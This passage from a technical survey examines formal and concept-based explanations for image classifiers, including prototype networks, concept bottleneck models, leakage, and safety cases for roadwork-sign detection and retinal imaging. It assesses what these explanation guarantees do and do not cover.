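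The algorithm starts with all units and goes through them one by one, removing each unit if every lead stays positive without it. This always produces a minimal set, but the order of removal determines which one. On a network that classified cats, dogs and birds using 512 units, the most careful ordering left an average of 354 units and took 331 milliseconds. A quicker rule left 372 in 6 milliseconds, and removing units in their original order left 434 in 5 milliseconds. The method then displays the selected units as a single heatmap, so the user doesn't have to read a list of hundreds of concepts.

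Duplicate units may be one reason these sets are so large. Suppose four identical wing units and one beak unit each add 1 point to a score, and the class again requires 4 points. Any four of the five units are then sufficient, and no smaller set is. The guarantee has to cover cases where three wing units drop to 0 while the fourth stays at 1, although exact copies can't do this. Redundancy shortened the explanation with the maximum but lengthens it with a sum. Hoarau and colleagues observed that several of their units encoded the same concept and called this harmless in practice. The guarantee still holds, but the duplicates probably make the sets larger.

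The limit of 1 on activations is also restrictive, because many current networks have units with no upper limit. Hoarau and colleagues added a function to their network to impose one. For networks without such a function, they suggest estimating the limits from samples, which would make the guarantee statistical.

### Bounds from prototypes

Part-prototype networks usually explain a prediction by showing the prototypes with the strongest matches. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, use two penguin species to show why this can mislead. In one picture, a "royal beak" prototype matches with a similarity of 8, no other prototype exceeds 3, and the network chooses "royal penguin" by 115 points to 47. In a second picture, the royal beak is again the strongest match at 8, but two emperor penguin prototypes reach 6 and 7, and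 the network chooses "emperor penguin" by 137 to 115. An explanation that showed only the strongest match would be the same for both pictures, even though the predictions differ.

*Abductive latent explanations* add information until the class is certain. The simplest version, top-k, lists prototypes from the strongest match downwards. The similarity of each unlisted prototype must then lie between zero and the lowest similarity on the list, and the algorithm stops when no values in this range could change the class. ProtoPNet explanations often show ten prototypes, but the average number needed to guarantee the class exceeded ten on six of seven datasets. The paper concludes that nearly all the original explanations were misleading, but averages alone can't establish this. Correctly classified cars, for example, needed an average of only 12.3 prototypes, so some of those images may have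 needed fewer than ten.

Wrong predictions needed longer lists, with an average of 141 prototypes for misclassified cars. A very long list could therefore be a warning that the prediction may be wrong.

A second version uses distances. If an explanation states the distance $d(z, p_i)$ between a patch and a prototype, the triangle inequality limits the distance to any other prototype $p_k$:

$$\lvert d(p_i, p_k) - d(z, p_i) \rvert \;\le\; d(z, p_k) \;\le\; d(p_i, p_k) + d(z, p_i)$$

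If two prototypes $p_i$ and $p_k$ are exact copies, $d(p_i, p_k)$ is zero, so the distance to one determines the distance to the other. If the grebe's five neck prototypes were exact copies, an explanation would need to mention only one of them for each patch. This version accounts for the dependence that Hoarau and colleagues' method ignores, but the user would not learn about the other four prototypes.

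*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends both versions to networks that don't use ordinary distances. In PIP-Net, the similarities at each position add up to 1, so if one prototype has a similarity of 0.9, the others can total at most 0.1. TesNet compares the directions of vectors, so the paper derives similar limits from angles. It also covers ProtoPool and a network whose prototypes are bell-shaped probability distributions. None of these calculations requires an external logic solver. The table shows the top-k results for CUB-200-2011.

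| Network | Accuracy | Average prototypes in the set | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 | 1.0 s |
| Bell-shaped prototypes | 81.4% | 95 | 0.3 s |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 | 0.2 s |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 | 2.1 s |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 | 1.0 s |

PIP-Net needs few prototypes partly because most of its final weights are zero and none are negative, so few prototypes can help a rival class. The number needed varies widely between pictures, with a standard deviation of 38 for PIP-Net and 156 for TesNet. The distance-based versions were much slower. The more elaborate one took about 40 minutes per picture for ProtoPNet, and both exceeded the time limit for TesNet and the bell-shaped prototypes.

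Soria and colleagues tested the networks without pruning and expect that pruning or merging prototypes would shorten the lists. The length of an explanation therefore depends on both how the network makes its decision and how many prototypes the designer kept.

### What the guarantee covers

A sufficient set guarantees the class only for the exact values in the explanation. If the wing detector's activation is 0.99 instead of 1, the guaranteed score is only 3.96, below the threshold of 4. The claim that this wing detector at 1 guarantees "albatross" is therefore much narrower than the claim that any picture with a wing like this is an albatross. To cover similar pictures, a set would have to guarantee the class across a stated range of its own values.

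The guarantee also depends on which values the other concepts may take. Hoarau and colleagues allow any activation from 0 to 1, including combinations that no photograph could produce, which makes the guarantee stronger but the sets larger. Canizales and colleagues consider only erasing a concept or leaving it unchanged, so even where monotonicity holds, their guarantee doesn't cover images in which another concept becomes stronger.

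No method guarantees that a concept means what its name or picture suggests. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, noise made a bird's stomach match a head prototype. A sufficient set that included this match would still guarantee the class, but a reader would believe the bird's head was responsible. Soria and colleagues acknowledge in their first paper that prototypes have no direct link to human concepts, and Hoarau and colleagues leave users to interpret the units.

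Named concepts don't solve this problem. When CLIP correctly identified satellite images of cropland, "fairy" and "coal" were each among the five most widely applicable explanations. CLIP's vectors for these words may happen to point in the same direction as some pattern in the fields. Sufficient sets can also guarantee a wrong prediction. The lakes that VGG19 mistook for pasture had thousands of sufficient sets for "pasture".

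## Limits in safety-critical use

A sufficient set can guarantee a wrong prediction, so even a formally correct explanation doesn't make a classifier safe. In medicine and driving, developers have to argue that a system is acceptably safe in the place where people will use it. An explanation can support that argument if it meets four conditions:

- It describes the model that people will actually use.
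- It still holds for unusual inputs, such as a road sign half covered in snow.
- Someone has measured how often it is wrong.
- A person can act on it in the time available.

### A safety case for roadwork signs

ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, requires developers to present a *safety case*, an argument that a component meets its safety requirements. The argument is structured as a tree, with that claim at the top and evidence at the ends of the branches. Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) built part of a safety case in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, for a car that hands control back to its driver when it recognises a roadwork sign.

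A requirement such as "the network shall detect roadwork signs" doesn't specify what a roadwork sign looks like, so a network could meet it in tests by using the wrong features. Costa de Araujo and colleagues address this with a *concept bottleneck model*, which makes its prediction in two steps:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The concept predictor $g$ turns the picture $x$ into values for named concepts, and the label predictor $f$ computes the class from those values alone. The training pictures therefore need labels for concepts as well as classes. Developers can train the two parts independently, sequentially or jointly. Costa de Araujo and colleagues trained $g$ first and rounded its outputs to 0 or 1 before training $f$.

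One study described 43 classes of German traffic signs with 43 concepts. A roadwork sign, for example, has a white main colour, a red border, a triangular shape and a construction-site symbol. These concepts support four claims in the safety case, but each of those claims still has a gap.

| Claim | Evidence from concepts | What remains unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is good enough | A set of concepts describes each sign | Objects that are harder to describe, such as pedestrians |
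| The design suits the task | People can read the concept values | How $g$ arrives at those values |
| Tests show adequate performance | Separate recall targets for the four roadwork concepts | The actual targets, and whether the concepts mean what their names suggest |
| The car detects failures on the road | Rules such as "exactly one shape" | Errors that produce a valid but wrong set of concepts |

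Averaged over 50 training runs, the bottleneck lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 97.3%. The best bottleneck model missed one roadwork sign, which it classified as a yield sign because it hadn't detected the construction-site symbol. The best ordinary network had higher recall on roadwork signs, but its errors on other signs came with no such clue to their cause.

In a test on 12,630 pictures, the model got every concept and the class right for 12,288. It got the class wrong for 285, and each of these also had at least one wrong concept. Costa de Araujo and colleagues take this as evidence of coherent reasoning. But each type of traffic sign has its own combination of concepts, so a correct list determines the class and $f$ only has to work like a lookup table. The result doesn't show that $g$ recognised the red border by looking at the border. In the remaining 57 pictures, the class was right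 but at least one concept was wrong, so a test of class accuracy alone would have missed these faulty explanations.

The rules for use on the road catch some errors. When the network found no concepts on a shaded priority sign, it broke the rules that require one main colour and one shape. But it broke no rule when it got seven concept values wrong and mistook a badly degraded picture of an ice warning for a "keep right" sign, because a blue, round sign with an arrow is valid. The missed roadwork sign broke no rule either, since a white triangle with a red border and no symbol is a valid yield sign. The concepts don't include the triangle's direction, which could have revealed the error because yield signs point down.

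Costa de Araujo and colleagues also propose measuring how serious an error is by its Hamming distance, the number of wrong concept values. The ice warning scores 7 and the missed roadwork sign only 1, although the safety case is meant to rule out missed roadwork signs. A useful measure would have to give more weight to the concepts that separate dangerous situations from harmless ones.

### Leakage and correlated concepts

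*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) describes *leakage*, in which concept values carry information about the class that the concepts' names don't suggest. Suppose a network outputs 0.97 for "red border" on roadwork signs and 0.94 on yield signs. Both values mean that the border is present, but the label predictor can use the difference to tell the signs apart. Rounding both values to 1 removes this difference. Costa de Araujo and colleagues rounded their concept values for this reason, and suspect that rounding explains part of their loss in accuracy.

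Rounding doesn't help if the network infers one concept from another. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) erased the bill from a photograph of a bird, and their network still confidently predicted the bill's colour, length and shape. It still confidently predicted two of these after they erased the whole head.

To study the cause, they generated pictures of simple 3D shapes and controlled how often the shapes appeared together. In one training set, a ring and a faceted ball always appeared together. When the shapes later appeared independently, the network recognised the ring with 99.5% accuracy but the ball with only 43.1%. It had apparently learned to detect the ring and predicted the ball along with it. In another training set, a cube and a sphere always appeared together, and accuracy fell to 66% for the cube and 78% for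 the sphere.

Accuracy on the ball began to fall when the correlation reached about 0.9, or a lower level when there was less training data. An ordinary test set didn't reveal the problem because it had the same correlation as the training pictures.

Real traffic signs showed a similar effect. The digits 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.64 in the data. Erasing the 1 from a sign hardly changed the prediction for either digit, while erasing the 2 changed both predictions. A car using this network could report one digit based on the other.

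A white main colour and a red border are among the most strongly correlated concepts in the same dataset, so good recall on both doesn't provide two independent pieces of evidence. This weakens the safety case for roadwork signs. Testing the network on signs edited to have only one of the two features would be more informative.

Heidemann and colleagues also tried giving more weight during training to pictures that contain only one of two correlated concepts. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy on the ball from 71.9% to 80.6%. The method only works if such pictures exist. On German roads, only stop signs are octagonal, so a developer would have to create pictures of octagons without the word "stop".

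### Concept names with pictures attached

A user of an ordinary bottleneck model can read the concept "construction site" but can't see what the network accepts as one. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, try to solve this by attaching prototypes to the names. A segmentation network first cuts the picture into parts. Another network matches each part to a learned prototype, and the part takes over the concepts of that prototype. If only prototypes 1 and 2 have the concept "red", then

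$$\text{red} \iff (\text{some part looks like } 1) \text{ or } (\text{some part looks like } 2)$$

A table lists every prototype with its picture and its concepts, so a person can check whether the names fit. If the prototype for "construction site" shows a patch of road instead of the symbol, the person can delete the prototype or correct its concepts. During training, each prototype is converted into a picture and back, which is meant to prevent it from carrying information the picture doesn't show. The model rounds its concept values to avoid leakage, and Colamonaco and colleagues report that it predicts as well as leading bottleneck models.

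The table is an improvement, because a person can find a wrong name before anyone uses the system. But "looks like" still refers to a similarity that a neural network computes. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, invisible noise distorted ProtoPNet's similarity scores, and a similar attack might work here. Even after checking what the prototypes show, a person can't tell from the table which new pictures will match them.

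### Accurate predictions from meaningless concepts

Labelling concepts in thousands of medical scans or road images is expensive. A *post-hoc concept bottleneck model* reduces this work by keeping a trained network fixed and adding a small layer that converts its activations into concept values. A new classifier then predicts the class from these values. The concept labels come from a separate dataset or a model such as CLIP.

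In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random directions. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Models with meaningful concept names did only slightly better than models with the same number of random directions.

A layer with two units shows why. Suppose their activations are $a_1$ and $a_2$, and two meaningless "concepts" mix them:

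$$c_1 = a_1 + 2a_2, \qquad c_2 = 3a_1 - a_2$$

A classifier can undo the mixing:

$$a_1 = \frac{c_1 + 2c_2}{7}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{3c_1 - c_2}{7}$$

It then has the original activations and can predict as well as before, whatever $c_1$ and $c_2$ are called. The same method works in a larger layer if there are at least as many concepts as directions in which the activations vary.

High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the concepts are right. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the concepts more directly on 36 classes of artificial pictures of objects with known shapes, colours and textures. For each model, they compared the learned classifier with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. If the concept values mean what their names suggest, the correct rule should work as well as the learned classifier.

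| Source of the concept labels | Accuracy of the learned classifier | Accuracy of the correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels for the task's own pictures | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| True labels for visually different pictures | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from the object detector Grounding DINO | 100% | 4% |

Random errors did little harm because they largely cancelled out during training, but consistent errors, such as a labelling model reporting a boat wherever there is water, don't cancel. The 4% for Grounding DINO is close to chance, but the test was hard for this detector, which learned from natural photographs and struggled with plain shapes on a white background. The learned classifier still hid the detector's failure completely.

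The accuracy of individual concepts can also be misleading. In the model that used Grounding DINO, 85% of the concept values were correct. But most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a model that usually predicts "absent" can reach similar accuracy and still be useless for identifying the object.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose a check for the case where the concept labels come from a separate dataset. They train a classifier to distinguish the activations for that dataset from those for the pictures in actual use. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the estimated distance between the two sets is

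$$d = 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$$

The distance is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it makes no mistakes. In experiments with four sets of artificial pictures, the correlation between this distance and the errors in the concept values was above 0.9. The check doesn't need concept labels for the new pictures, so a hospital could run it on its own scans before relying on the concepts. It can indicate that the concepts may be wrong, but it can't provide the error rate needed for a safety case.

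### Other test pictures, other explanations

The choice of pictures affects other concept methods too. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* explained one scene classifier twice, using two different datasets with concept labels. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 units very different labels depending on the dataset, and one unit changed from a "pool table" detector to a "horse" detector. Concept vectors for the same word had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08 between the two datasets. For the class "hockey arena", a third method listed a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard with one dataset, but a plaything and a road with the other.

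The classifier was the same throughout, so at least half of these explanations must be incomplete. The paper recommends choosing labelled pictures that resemble the training data. For a safety case, the labelled pictures should also resemble those the system will process in use, such as scans from the hospital's own machines.

The same paper found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. The explanation for a classifier's "bathroom" prediction used the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, but a simple model recognised each of these less well than the classifier recognised bathrooms. The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes, where 100% is perfect. The network therefore probably does not first detect these objects and then use them to classify the room as a bathroom.

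### Whether people can use the explanations

The same researchers then asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in a picture and predict which of four classes the classifier had chosen. They adapted the study from HIVE, an earlier design for testing visual explanations on people.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Predictions correct | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
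| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example pictures only | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

More concepts took more time without improving the predictions, and even eight concepts were barely better than example pictures. Given a choice of explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. A driver who has to take over the car doesn't have 17 seconds, so these explanations are more useful to developers and investigators than to drivers.

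The study used only pictures for which the explanation led to the classifier's actual prediction, so it couldn't test whether people notice when an explanation is misleading.

*When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) came closer to that question with an experiment on railway safety. A simulated AI system judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger, and explained each decision with a concept made up of similar image snippets. The 33 participants decided whether the system was right and rated its performance. In some cases, the snippets showed people in the wrong position relative to the tracks, even though position is crucial for judging danger. In others, the position was right but the people's actions differed, as one would expect from a system that has learned to ignore irrelevant actions.

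Participants were very sensitive to errors about the position. But they rated the system about as low when the snippets showed varied actions as when every snippet showed the same wrong action. People may therefore notice a serious error in an explanation and also distrust a system for generalising correctly. Müller created the explanations by hand, so the experiment measured how people react to different kinds of imprecision, not how often a real system would produce them.

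### An audit of eye images

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) tested concept explanations on photographs of the retina. It compared two systems that report lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye). MedSAM outlines these structures, while a vision-language model describes them in answer to a fixed prompt.

The audit divided each of 40 photographs into about seven regions and blacked out 50 different combinations of them. It then trained a small additional model to predict how much each reported concept would change when particular regions were blacked out. This model explained 85% of the variation in those changes for MedSAM and 51% for the vision-language model.

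A close fit does not show that a system relies on the right part of an image. For lesions in MedSAM, the additional model explained 84% to 89% of the variation in each of the four datasets, but the regions it identified as important matched the reference lesion labels with an AUC of only 0.18 to 0.37, where 0.5 is chance. This measurement is coarse, with only seven regions per image, but it does not support the claim that MedSAM's lesion reports depend on the lesions. Several of the corresponding figures for the vision-language model are identical to figures for another measure elsewhere in the paper, which suggests a copying error.

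Mollapour and colleagues also added a date or the logo of Britain's National Health Service to the photographs and measured how much the important regions stayed the same. An overlap of 1 means no change. MedSAM's overlap was 0.96 to 0.98 for the optic disc after they added a date, but only 0.25 to 0.43 for blood vessels after they added the logo. A single reliability score for the whole system would not show this difference.

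The audit covers only part of what a doctor would need to know. Neither system made a diagnosis in these tests, so the results can't show whether a diagnosis depends on the reported concepts. No clinicians took part, and blacked-out regions don't look like anything in a real eye.

Besides the risk from accidental marks, someone can deliberately change an explanation without changing the prediction, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with noise. A correct prediction is therefore no evidence that its explanation is intact. This matters most when the people who supply the explanations also want a regulator to approve the system.

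### Flagging unusual decisions

A system can look for decisions that differ from its usual ones, so that a person doesn't have to check every explanation. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mixture of Gaussian-distributed Prototypes with Generative Modelling* that single-point prototypes aren't suitable for finding such decisions. A distribution works better because it also describes how much normal cases vary.

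Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, apply this idea to classifiers that are already trained. In their method, PCX (prototypical concept-based explanations), a prototype is a typical way of reaching a decision rather than a part of an object. PCX first calculates how much each concept contributes to the class score, using individual units as concepts. The contributions for one picture form a vector $\nu$. PCX collects these vectors for all training pictures of a class $k$ and fits a *Gaussian mixture*, a sum of several bell-shaped distributions:

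$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k)$$

Each bell curve has a centre $\mu_i^k$, which is the prototype, a matrix $\Sigma_i^k$ that describes its spread, and a weight $\lambda_i^k$. One of the flamingo prototypes represents birds standing in water. If a new picture has a low value of $p^k(\nu)$, the network has reached its decision in an unusual way. The difference $\nu - \mu_i^k$ shows which concepts contributed more or less than usual. For one flamingo, water contributed more than usual and the colour red less.

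Dreyer and colleagues tested whether PCX could separate bird photographs from unrelated pictures, such as rooms and textures. Its average AUC was 98.0%, compared with 92.0% for a common method that uses the network's highest class probability. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a different method was slightly better on average. PCX did much worse at the harder task of recognising outliers from related animal classes, with an AUC between 71% and 83% depending on the network. Unusual cases in medicine and driving are often closer to this harder task. For example, a picture of an eye with a rare disease still resembles other pictures of eyes.

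PCX also revealed two problems that a search for outliers alone would miss. The most typical concept for the ImageNet class "carton" was a Chinese watermark, so a carton with the watermark counts as normal even though the network is using a shortcut. The network also misclassified a blurred picture of a scene as a Windsor tie, and PCX classed the decision as normal because many training pictures of ties were blurred too. Someone therefore has to inspect the prototypes before relying on PCX to flag unusual decisions.

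The method can help developers find shortcuts and send unusual cases to a person. However, Dreyer and colleagues warn that the estimates of spread become unstable when there are few images, so the method is less suitable as the only safeguard, particularly for rare classes.

### Shortcuts with a backup

Redundancy makes harmful shortcuts harder to find. Suppose one hospital's camera prints a logo and a date on every photograph, and most of the diseased eyes in the training data come from that hospital. A network might learn the following score for "disease":

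$$S = 4\max(\text{logo}, \text{date}) + \text{lesion}$$

If an auditor masks only the logo or only the date, the score doesn't change because the other mark still contributes 4 points. The auditor may conclude that the network ignores both marks, even though every healthy eye photographed at that hospital gets 4 points towards a diagnosis of disease. The small effect of masking an animal's ears in MACE was ambiguous for the same reason, but here the wrong conclusion could harm patients.

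Masking both marks together would reveal the shortcut, as would adding one of them to a photograph from another hospital, which raises the score by 4. But adding marks one at a time isn't always enough. If the network used the minimum of the two instead of the maximum, adding one mark to a clean photograph would have no effect. An audit should therefore remove suspected shortcuts and add them, both separately and together.

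Redundancy can also make a network harder to repair. If two units detect the logo, deleting one may change nothing, while removing a broader direction can damage useful concepts correlated with the shortcut. Erogullari and colleagues found that suppressing shortcuts with concept vectors at right angles to one another affected correlated concepts less than using ordinary concept vectors, but someone still has to check that no other copy of the shortcut remains.

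Useful features can also have copies, but these add protection only if they don't all fail on the same pictures. Suppose two detectors for the construction-site symbol each miss it in 1% of pictures. If their errors are independent, both miss it in 0.01% of pictures. If both fail on the same blurred pictures, that figure stays at 1%, and the second detector adds no protection. In Zhang's experiments, unpruned networks were more robust than pruned ones to random damage to their activations, but blur or snow can affect every copy at once.

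This happened with the traffic signs, where one degraded picture of an ice warning produced seven wrong concept values and the shaded priority sign lost all three of its concepts. Likewise, five matching neck prototypes listed for a grebe could all depend on the same few pixels, even though they may look like independent confirmations. Before counting redundant concepts as backups, developers would need to measure how often they fail together on pictures with the blur, shade and snow that the system will encounter on the road.
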